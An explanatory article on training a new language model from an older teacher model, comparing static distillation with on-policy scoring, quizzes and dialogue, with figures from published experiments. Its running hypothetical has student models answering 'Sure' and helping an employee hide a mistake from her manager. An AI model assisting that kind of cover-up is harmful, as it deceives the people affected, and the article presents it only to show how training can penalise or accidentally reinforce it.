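# Teaching a new AI model by interaction with an older one, compared with static distillation

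## Teacher models, student models and what makes teaching interactive

A developer can train a new language model, the student, using an existing model as its teacher. In the simplest arrangement, the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the developer trains the student to reproduce those answers. This is a static form of what researchers call distillation, because the teacher finishes its work before the student begins. In other arrangements, the two models run side by side. The student produces something, and the teacher scores it, grades it as a quiz, corrects it, or discusses it over several exchanges. People call all of these interactive, but they differ so much that a reader can learn little from the word alone about what an experiment did. When the teacher is an older model and the student its successor, the choice of arrangement may also affect whether the successor keeps the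 older model's values and judgement or only learns to reproduce its answers.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) write this probability as p(yₙ | y₍<ₙ₎, x), where yₙ is the n-th token of the answer, x is the prompt, and y₍<ₙ₎ is the prefix, meaning the tokens of the answer already written. Because every prediction depends on the prefix, one odd token near the start can affect the rest of the answer.

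The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into pre-training, in which developers feed the model an immense amount of text over weeks or months, and later stages that refine the result. Fine-tuning is one of the later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones.

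### Where distillation comes from

The name "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. A very large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are combined, predicts well but needs too much computation to serve many users, so Hinton's group trained a small network to imitate it. This worked better than ordinary training because the large network's probabilities for wrong answers contain useful information. For example, a network that recognises an image of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot". The full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets, shows which mistakes are reasonable, while an ordinary label contains only "BMW".

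On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network trained on labels alone made 146 errors. With the soft targets added it made 74, against 67 for the large network. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the examples used to train the student. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely. The student had learned about 3s from the probability the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits, so the teacher's outputs carried information about more than the digit shown.

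With language models, the developer can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities across the vocabulary at every token, or train it only on the teacher's text. If the teacher is a black box, meaning that its text is available but its probabilities are not, the developer can only train on the text.

### Why an older model might teach its successor

Distillation normally runs from a stronger model to a weaker one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a method which needs an existing teacher cannot directly advance the state of the art. But an older model can still teach useful habits to a newer and perhaps more capable one, because a model fresh from pre-training has no settled way of refusing a request or admitting a mistake. The developer has already trained such habits into the older model and has watched how they hold up with real users.

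Models also lose habits easily. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes using a model's earlier version to restore most of a skill its successor had lost. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, scored 85% on a test of following instructions and 18% on questions about the company's internal documents. Training on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% chat raised the second score to 36% but cut the first to 79%. (With documents alone, instruction-following fell to 45%.) The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher, and instruction-following recovered to 83% while knowledge of the documents rose to 41%. The teacher and student were the same size, and the restored skill was following formatting and similar instructions, which is fairly different from moral judgement.

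In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) argue that, on problems with checkable answers, a good critic need not be a better model than the student, but it does need information the student lacks, which researchers call privileged information. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, the teacher and student could be the same model, with only the teacher given the reference solution. By analogy, an older model given a written statement of values (a constitution) might usefully correct a stronger successor, though a constitution is a much less definite guide to the right answer in a particular case than a reference solution is for a maths problem.

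### Four things that "interactive" can mean

The first condition is that the student writes the training text. A student trained only on another model's sentences gets no practice continuing its own, including those with mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is known as exposure bias. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply the condition strictly, requiring the text to come from the student's current version. Answers saved from earlier in training go stale, and having the teacher rescore them updates only the scores, not the text. Training on student-written text does not require a teacher that reacts to it. Song and Zheng give the example of SPIN, a 2024 method that contrasts answers from the student's previous version with a fixed set of demonstrations.

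A teacher can respond to the student's text with a number for each token, a verdict on the whole answer, or a written comment, and these carry different amounts of information. A verdict covers only the answer the student wrote, while a full set of token probabilities also covers the alternatives it didn't choose. A black-box teacher can give verdicts and comments, but it can't supply those probabilities.

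A teacher model can also choose the next prompts based on the student's errors, as a tutor sets more fractions for a pupil who gets them wrong. The lessons themselves may still be static, because the teacher can answer the missed questions without looking at what the student wrote.

Finally, the two models may converse over several turns. In *INTERACT* (2024), the student leads. Depending on the condition, it either gets a condensed summary of the material followed by a quiz, or asks the teacher questions and takes a quiz after each turn. Klissarov and colleagues have the teacher lead. After each failed attempt, the teacher hints at what went wrong, but it is instructed not to reveal the answer.

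A method can combine these features in almost any way. In on-policy distillation, for instance, the student writes text and the teacher responds to it, but the teacher usually doesn't choose the lessons or converse with the student. An experiment that compares a fixed set of answers with a tutor that converses, corrects and selects exercises may change all four features at once. If the tutored student does better, the result can't show which change was responsible.

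### One prompt under four methods

Suppose an employee tells a chat assistant that she sent a client the wrong figures last week and her manager hasn't noticed. She wants help wording Friday's report so that he never notices.

Under static distillation, the teacher answers her. It declines to disguise the error and offers to draft a short note telling the manager what happened and how she will fix it. The developer stores the prompt with this reply and trains the student to give each token of the reply a higher probability, given the tokens before it. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the record also shows which other tokens the teacher might have written at each position. The record contains nothing about what this student would have written, so it could be used equally well to train any other student.

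In token scoring, the student writes the reply and the teacher only scores each token. Suppose the reply opens with "Sure" and goes on to bury the correct figures in an appendix. The teacher processes the prompt and the reply, and at each position computes the probability it would have given the student's token. If the student gave "Sure" a probability of one third and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.01/0.333), or about −3.5, which is a heavy penalty. The heaviest penalties may not fall where a human reader would put the blame, because once a reply has begun as a cover-up, the rest of the cover-up may be quite predictable and so lightly penalised. Thinking Machines observed this on a puzzle, where the teacher penalised the phrases that led the student astray and barely penalised the wrong final answer that followed from them.

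A quiz gives the student variants of the case. In one, the manager has asked directly about the figures; in another, the figures are drug doses; in a third, the employee has already confessed and only wants the report to sound less abject. The student might handle the first two well but refuse the third, even though nothing is being hidden. The questions, answers and marks would then suggest that it confuses tact with concealment. Marking the answers doesn't change the student, but the teacher can use the marks to fill the next batch with cases about tact, and the developer can then train the student on that batch by either of the methods above.

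In a dialogue, the student drafts the evasive report and the teacher asks what the manager will do with figures he believes are correct. The student redrafts and mentions the error in passing. The teacher objects that a busy reader would miss it, so the student opens the third draft with it. The developer then has to decide whether and how to use the transcript. They could train on the last draft alone, on all of the student's turns, or on the teacher's objections as well, or they could leave the transcript unused.

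### What remains when the conversation ends

In that last case the student has improved its report without learning anything lasting, because its weights haven't changed. The teacher's objections influenced the student's next tokens by being part of the conversation, and this use of information in the current conversation is called in-context learning. If another employee makes the same request in a new conversation, the student is as likely as before to begin with "Sure". A change in the weights carries over to every later conversation, including ones that have nothing to do with employers.

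Many experiments on teaching by dialogue study only what happens within the conversation, without updating the student's weights. For example, *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) paired thirteen open-weight models as students and teachers on mathematics, programming and puzzles, with up to ten attempts at each problem. Much of the improvement also appeared when students retried without any comment from a teacher, so a better final answer is weak evidence that the student used the advice, and even weaker evidence that it retained it.

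Klissarov and colleagues combine the two kinds of change. The student first tries to use the teacher's comments within a conversation. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 if it runs out of turns, and training then updates its weights. The update mainly strengthens the student's ability to take correction, rather than storing the correction itself. A model trained this way on cases like the employee's might still propose the cover-up and drop it only when someone objected.

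A lesson can be kept after the conversation ends by training it into the model's weights. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation, in which one copy of a model sees a solution, a demonstration or some feedback, and its predictions then train a second copy that does not see that material. The lesson can also be kept outside the weights. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) count stored notes and tools, and the software that runs the model, as places where a teacher's knowledge can be kept. For example, an older model could leave its successor a file of advice about awkward requests, which would remain available across conversations as long as the software kept showing it to the new model.

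### Measuring the distance between student and teacher

Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities requires a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and it comes in two directions. Write t(j) for the probability that the teacher gives to token j, s(j) for the student's, and ln for the natural logarithm:

Forward KL = Σⱼ t(j) · ln( t(j) / s(j) )

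Reverse KL = Σⱼ s(j) · ln( s(j) / t(j) )

Forward KL and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's token probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each disagreement by the probability the teacher gives the token, while reverse KL weights it by the student's probability.

In a simplified example, the first token of the reply to the employee has only three candidates. "I" begins a polite refusal, "Telling" begins advice to tell the manager, and "Sure" begins the cover-up.

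| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.495 | 0.98 | 0.333 |
| "Telling" | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.333 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.333 |
| Forward KL from teacher | 0 | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| Reverse KL from teacher | 0 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

B is much closer to the teacher by forward KL. The teacher uses "Telling" half the time but A almost never does, and that one token adds 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.01), or about 1.93, to A's total. A is closer by reverse KL, because B gives a third of its probability to "Sure", which the teacher hardly ever uses, and this adds about 1.17 to B's total. Forward KL thus favours a student that covers all of the teacher's options, even if it also gives some probability to tokens the teacher would avoid. Reverse KL favours a student that concentrates on one of the teacher's likely options and drops the other. Neither preference is obviously right for a model's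 conduct, since B helps with the cover-up one time in three and A almost never advises honesty.

The conflict arises only while the student doesn't match its teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, note that forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, a student identical to its teacher, and that near this optimum they push the weights in the same direction. But *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the conditions for the two to agree, such as a student with enough capacity, rarely hold for large language models. Zucchet and Linderman proved that when training with forward KL has converged but the student still differs from its teacher, the student's average entropy (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability) exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining forward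 KL. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy instead, though they found exceptions in a toy model when the teacher was too hard to imitate.

The direction of KL and the source of the training text are separate choices, although by custom static distillation usually uses forward KL and on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL. Agarwal and colleagues trained students on their own text with both directions and found that the best choice depended on the task. When Zucchet and Linderman varied the two choices separately, on mathematics problems with a small Qwen3 student, the direction of KL had two to three times as much effect on entropy as the source of the text. A developer who has only the teacher's text is limited to forward KL, because training on the text amounts to forward KL and reverse KL requires the teacher's probabilities.

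## Static distillation: training on a fixed set of teacher answers

In static distillation, the developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer each one (often several times), throws out the bad answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its model of that name, documents one large case in detail. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

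DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It checked some with fixed rules and others by having an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them with a reference answer. It also dropped reasoning traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, because people found them hard to read. About 600,000 examples remained. DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and what it calls "self-cognition", partly by reusing V3's training data. It trained R1 on the combined set, then fine-tuned smaller open models on the same data.

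Filtering is harder when there is no reference answer. In the example of the employee who wants to hide her mistake from her manager, a person or another model would have to judge which of the teacher's replies to keep.

### The loss for text and the loss for probabilities

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicts its training data. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set out the two usual losses for machine translation. Write p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's. If the developer has only the teacher's text y, the loss is

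Text loss = −Σₙ ln p(yₙ | y₍<ₙ₎, x)

so the student pays heavily wherever it gave the teacher's token a low probability. If the developer also has the teacher's probabilities, the loss is

Probability loss = −Σₙ Σⱼ q(j | y₍<ₙ₎, x) · ln p(j | y₍<ₙ₎, x)

where j runs over the whole vocabulary. As Song and Zheng point out, at each position this second loss equals the forward KL plus the teacher's own entropy. Training the student can't change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the loss lowers the forward KL.

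Student A from the earlier table almost always begins its reply with "I", while the teacher begins with "Telling" half the time. If the stored reply begins with "Telling", A's text loss on that token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If it begins with "I", the loss is 0.02. The probability loss is about 2.3 in both cases, and the text loss averages to the same value over many sampled replies. One stored reply therefore gives a noisy version of the information in the full probabilities, and a developer without access to those probabilities can reduce the noise by sampling more replies.

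Kim and Rush instead used a single translation per sentence. They wanted to weight every possible translation by the probability the teacher gave it, but the number of possible translations grows exponentially with length. So they used the teacher's best translation, as found by beam search, a procedure that keeps the few most promising partial sentences at each step.

This crude substitute worked well. On English to German, a student trained on human translations scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when it picked the most probable word at each step. Adding the teacher's word probabilities for those human sentences raised the score to 15.4, and training on the teacher's translations instead raised it to 18.9. The teacher, with more than twice as many parameters, scored 17.7 using the same word-by-word method and 19.5 with beam search. Kim and Rush suggest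 that the student no longer wasted capacity on the full range of possible translations. On average it gave 16.9% of its probability to a single translation, up from 0.9%. The comparison doesn't show that training on text works better than training on probabilities in general, because the two students were trained on different sentences. Losing variety like this is acceptable in translation, but a model learning how to respond to people might lose some of the teacher's good responses along with the bad ones.

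### Practical advantages of a fixed dataset

The developer can read a fixed dataset before any student trains on it. If a problem turns up later, the developer can delete the examples that caused it and train again. The developer can also retire an old teacher once its answers are stored. Other people can use the data too. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys several groups that tried to reproduce R1's smaller students by fine-tuning on maths and coding problems paired with checked R1 traces.

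Developers can also filter within an answer, removing some parts and keeping the rest. Luo and colleagues describe a coding agent adapting a program to a new release of a library. The agent replaces a removed function everywhere, breaks something else, undoes the change, adds a small wrapper instead, and runs all the tests. A developer can remove the details specific to that program and keep the debugging strategy. But if the developer also removes the failed attempt, the example no longer shows the student how to back out of a mistake.

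Cutting a teacher's reasoning short can harm a student more than removing it entirely. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned to operate websites from a teacher's complete reasoning traces succeeded on 41.5% of test tasks, and one trained without the traces succeeded on 33.6%. Cutting each block of reasoning to 500 characters lowered the success rate to 31.0%, and cutting it to 250 lowered it to 26.8%, probably because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

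### How errors can compound

Careful filtering does not remove exposure bias from training on a fixed dataset, so one mistake can still lead to another. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs by imitation had already studied this problem.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert a student can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the expert at an average rate of e per step in situations the expert reached. The chance that the student makes at least one mistake is at most e × T. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and gets the full penalty of 1 at every later step, so that mistake can add up to T to its total penalty. The student's expected total penalty therefore exceeds the expert's by at most e × T².

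With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the student has at most a 10% chance of going wrong, and if it does, it makes at most 100 mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 10. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be 0.1.

Some problems behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes, which gives about 4.7 for these values of e and T. The same formula describes a chain of yes-or-no outputs, each computed from the one before, where one slip inverts all later outputs until a second slip flips them back.

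Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels every situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the learner on the whole dataset, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best on a validation test. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. In a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text the student has written so far, and the label is the token the teacher would write next.

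When the learner's error rate on its own situations is e, the extra cost is at most u × T × e. Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If a mistake costs the expert up to five steps' worth of trouble, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5. If even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is back to 10. (The guarantee for DAgger itself also includes a constant that doesn't grow with T, so at these small values the difference in growth means more than the exact numbers.)

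The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, and whether the learner can reach a low error rate in the messier situations it creates. Neither is certain for language models. For example, a teacher shown the first half of a well-written cover-up may continue it rather than recover.

Both formulas are worst-case bounds and don't predict what a typical student will do. Many disagreements between two language models are harmless, such as one writing "but" where the other would write "however". *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also showed that the usual reading of the quadratic bound is too pessimistic. The older analysis fixes the per-step error and bounds the damage it can do. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations and analyse training with the text loss given above. They bound how far the student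 can depart from the expert over the whole sequence, rather than adding up errors step by step.

If the total penalty on a task stays within a fixed range regardless of the task's length, T, a student can learn long tasks from no more demonstrations than short ones. If the total can grow with length, the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T, as in DAgger. Without further assumptions, querying the expert during training provably can't improve on this.

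The result for penalties that grow with length requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation and a student that applies the same rule at every step. Language models meet the second condition because they reuse the same weights at every position, but a teacher that samples its tokens doesn't meet the first. For experts that act at random, Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless recovery from mistakes is possible. They also mostly assume that the student can match the expert exactly, which a small student usually can't. In their simplified tests on text generation, performance was largely independent of length, though less clearly than in a walking simulation and an Atari game. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether errors compound in real language models, and later work has tested this directly.

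### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, many groups used static distillation to fine-tune small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from conversations people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

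Results were very different on tests with definite answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. More imitation data did little to improve knowledge, coding or problem solving, and sometimes made them worse, but larger starting models did steadily better.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. The students also sounded authoritative in 98% of their answers, up from 57%. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss their errors. Gudibande and colleagues thought most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, and warned that training it to imitate answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess.

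Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, the same model scored 27%. The students also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, writing less toxic text and declining questionable requests in a similar way. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to pass on an older model's conduct, but the students may have copied only the style of ChatGPT's refusals, and a toxicity score doesn't measure how well they would judge unfamiliar cases.

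### What reasoning traces changed

By 2025, the broad pessimism about students' ability no longer held for mathematics and code. DeepSeek's students, built on Qwen and Llama models, were trained only by supervised fine-tuning on the fixed set of about 800,000 examples. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematical reasoning and coding. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled students also outperformed small models that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning.

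This corrects the 2023 result more than it contradicts it. Gudibande and colleagues had said that imitation would need a far larger and better dataset or a more capable starting model, and DeepSeek had both. Its examples averaged about 5,400 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, nearly thirty times the largest amount in the 2023 study. Three quarters of the examples were mathematics and code, the subjects on which the students did so well, so the success looks partly like narrow imitation on a huge scale. The examples also included the steps leading to each answer, and DeepSeek had checked the answers. Because all of these things changed at once, it's hard to say how much each contributed.

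Traces may also reduce exposure bias. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps traces in which the teacher makes a mistake and then corrects it, so the student trains on some examples of recovering from mistakes. But these are the teacher's mistakes, and the student may make different ones.

The effect of static distillation on a model's character is less clear. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* leaves the effect on values and personality to future research. Developers have since tried static training on reasons and stories, but that is a rather different method.

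### What students take from a trace

More recent work suggests that the student learns the style of the dataset, which may differ from the teacher's usual style. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the student, Qwen3-8B, backtracked in every trace before training, about 11.9 times per thousand tokens. The 40,000 training traces, written by Kimi K3, contained only 0.23 backtracks per thousand tokens. After fine-tuning, the student's rate fell to 0.27, and later training on its own output raised it only to 0.33. Kimi K3 had been shown the correct chemical product before writing and told to produce a concise trace under fixed headings, either of which could explain why it rarely backtracked. An older model writing lessons for its successor would likewise pass on whatever style its instructions produced.

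A student that imitates the style of reasoning doesn't necessarily gain its benefits. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of about a billion parameters or less on solutions from teachers that ranged from long-winded reasoning models to short-answer ones. The students of the reasoning teachers shared a small set of directions in their weight changes. Deleting these directions reduced words such as "wait" and "recheck" to between 0.2% and 10% of their former rate and left short, complete solutions, although in some cases deleting random directions worked nearly as well. Adding the shared directions at double strength to a student of a short-answer teacher brought the hesitant words back, but that student rarely finished a solution.

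In 41 of the 54 combinations of student and teacher, the student scored below its own untrained version. These students were tiny, and even the short-answer teacher could solve every training problem, so the result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's larger students. But it does show that students trained on reasoning traces can copy a teacher's style without gaining its ability, the pattern seen in 2023.

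A better teacher doesn't always help. Song and Zheng review experiments on ordinary web text in which, for a student of fixed size and a fixed amount of training, improving the teacher helped at first and then made the student worse. An older, weaker teacher is therefore not necessarily a handicap. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) discusses a similar problem with individual traces, where a higher-quality trace can lose its advantage if it is a poor match for the student. Its method takes reasoning that the student wrote, repairs it using supplied evidence, and trains the student on the repaired version. The dataset is still fixed, but another student couldn't use it as well.

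## On-policy distillation: the teacher scores what the student writes

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to text: the student writes the answers, and the teacher's next-token probabilities take the place of the expert's labels.

### The training loop

The developer needs a student, a teacher whose token probabilities are available, and a set of prompts, which don't need answers. As before, write p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's. Thinking Machines implements one round of training as follows:

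1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the current student answer them. The company's default is 64 prompts with four answers each.
2. Run the teacher once over each prompt and answer to get its probability for each of the student's tokens. The teacher writes nothing.
3. Score each token: aₙ = ln q(yₙ | y₍<ₙ₎, x) − ln p(yₙ | y₍<ₙ₎, x).
4. Adjust the student's weights to lower −Σₙ aₙ · ln p(yₙ | y₍<ₙ₎, x), treating every aₙ as a fixed number. This pushes tokens with a positive score up and tokens with a negative score down.
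5. Throw the answers away and start again with the updated student.

Averaged over all the tokens the student might have written at a given point, the score is minus the reverse KL, so lowering the loss makes the student more like the teacher on the kind of text the student writes. Each score covers only the next token, so a harmless-looking token that leads to a dead end fifty tokens later isn't penalized for it. Thinking Machines tried counting later scores towards earlier tokens and saw no improvement. Scoring one token at a time also lets the teacher score an answer before the student has finished it.

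Some developers compare several likely tokens at each position instead of only the one the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that this made little difference. But *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 19.8% improvement from a method of this kind, so the benefit probably depends on the models.

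The approach goes back to Generalized Knowledge Distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, at about the same time as another group's similar method, MiniLLM. At each step, the Agarwal group's algorithm randomly selects either the student's own fresh answer or one from a fixed dataset for the student to train on. The developer sets the probability of using the student's answer, from 0 (static distillation) to 1 (fully on-policy), and chooses how to measure the student's distance from the teacher.

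The students were T5 models of 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual static methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. On-policy training with 5% of the news articles and no human summaries beat static training on the whole dataset with summaries included. All the students had already had supervised fine-tuning, because the method relies on a student that can write passable answers for the teacher to score.

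### One penalised token

Student B from the earlier table begins its reply to the employee with "I", "Telling" or "Sure", each with a probability of one third. If it writes "Sure", to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.01, the score is about −3.5.

Suppose the student stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each candidate token and converts these logits into probabilities. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × a × (1 − p) to the logit of the written token and −0.1 × a × p to every other logit, where p is the probability of the token whose logit is changing. The logit for "Sure" falls by 0.23 and the other two rise by 0.12. The probability of "Sure" drops from 33% to 26%, while the probabilities of "I" and "Telling" rise to 37% each.

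The teacher scores this particular student's text, but its whole response to "Sure" is one number, with no reason or question for the student. The score could be the same whether the teacher was responding to an overly chirpy tone or to a cover-up. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from mathematics, where a teacher may prefer "4" to "four" or "so" to "therefore". The loss treats these preferences the same way as corrections to the reasoning.

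The score also depends only on the probabilities the teacher and student give a token, not on whether the token is good. So when a student behaves better than its teacher in some respect, training pulls it back towards the teacher. If a more careful student gave "Sure" a probability of only 0.005, the same teacher would score it at +0.7, and training would make the cover-up more likely.

### Results and costs

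Thinking Machines tested the method on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher-written answers, which brought the score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps.

The company extended the trend from the static stage and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. The extra training would take 1.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, plus 3.4 × 10²¹ for a teacher to write the answers. The on-policy stage took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ in total, including the teacher's scoring. That is about a ninth of the computation if the answers already exist and a thirtieth if they don't.

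These ratios apply only to the last stretch of training, after a large static stage, and the figure for static distillation is a projection. The teachers also differed: QwQ-32B wrote the static answers, while Qwen3-8B scored the student's. The compute figures assume a 32-billion-parameter scorer, although the smaller one worked slightly better.

On-policy distillation needs less computation than reinforcement learning because the teacher scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer. Thinking Machines quotes results from the Qwen team, whose model went from 55.0% on AIME'24 to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. In its own test, the company trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then used it to teach a copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher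 in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation overall. Reinforcement learning was still necessary, since the teacher had to learn the skill that way before it could pass it on.

The company also trained a student on a single prompt, a calculus limit, using 5,120 of the student's answers. The student roughly matched its teacher on AIME'24. It can't have learned much new mathematics from one limit, so it probably learned the teacher's general way of working through a problem.

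### Prefixes the teacher would never write

On-policy distillation trains the student on prefixes it wrote itself, but these are unfamiliar to the teacher. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues cut long student answers off at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, and 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. *O²PD* (2026) reports the same pattern on easier problems, where the teacher solves 85.8% on its own but fewer as the student-written opening gets longer.

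Long answers can also destabilise training. In experiments by Li's group, limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per answer worked best, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 collapsed late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the instability appeared first at the ends of answers and then spread towards the beginnings.

Once the prefix contains an error, the teacher may build on it. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this harms the student. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 904 problems that it got wrong at least a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The same software raised a weaker student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems. The size of the harm is very uncertain, since the main test had 30 problems and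 three repeats of one configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points.

Armandpour and colleagues found that a teacher's useful guidance came mainly when the student was failing, which seems to point the other way. At points where a student's answer could branch, they sampled many continuations to estimate which next token most often led to success. They then measured how well the change the teacher encouraged agreed with the change that would most improve the student's chances, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a reading test, the average was 0.058 along wrong answers and 0.001 along right ones, so most of the teacher's influence had little to do with success in either case.

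The two results can be reconciled if the teacher helps when an answer is about to go wrong and becomes less useful afterwards. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) supports this reading. Its teacher reached the right result less often when it took over later in a wrong answer, so the method trains on all of a correct answer but only on the early part of a failed one.

### When the student has nowhere better to go

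A penalty works only if the student already gives a better opening a reasonable probability. Suppose another student begins its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time, "Certainly" 9.8%, and "I" and "Telling" 0.1% each. The teacher gives "Sure" and "Certainly" 0.5% each and divides the rest between the other two. If the student writes "Sure", the score is −5.2, a heavier penalty than before. With the same learning rate, "Sure" falls to 89.0%, "Certainly" rises to 10.7%, and "I" and "Telling" stay at 0.1%. About 99% of the probability that "Sure" lost went to "Certainly", which also begins a cover-up.

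In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real training. The student's tokens also interfere with one another, because all positions in an answer share the same weights. When the researchers updated a model on a single position, the probability of the token written there nearly always moved in the direction of its score. When they updated it on many positions at once, this happened only about half the time.

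In one pair of models, the teacher gave almost no probability to the token the student used to end an answer. That one token, with a score of −22.5, accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 positions had on each other's updates. With the end token suppressed, the student drifted into long, repetitive answers. The two models still agreed closely about the next token in this text, so a developer watching only their agreement would have thought training was going well.

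Zhang's group switched to forward KL wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. Forward KL raises the probability of those tokens even when the student hasn't written them. This improved average accuracy in mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points over scoring only the written token.

### Discarding rollouts that contradict the outcome

If a program can check the final answer, the developer can compare the teacher's scores with the result. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Reward-Aligned On-Policy Distillation, which averages the token scores over each rollout. It keeps a correct rollout if the average is zero or positive, and an incorrect one if the average is zero or negative. It drops the others because training on them would discourage a right answer or encourage a wrong one.

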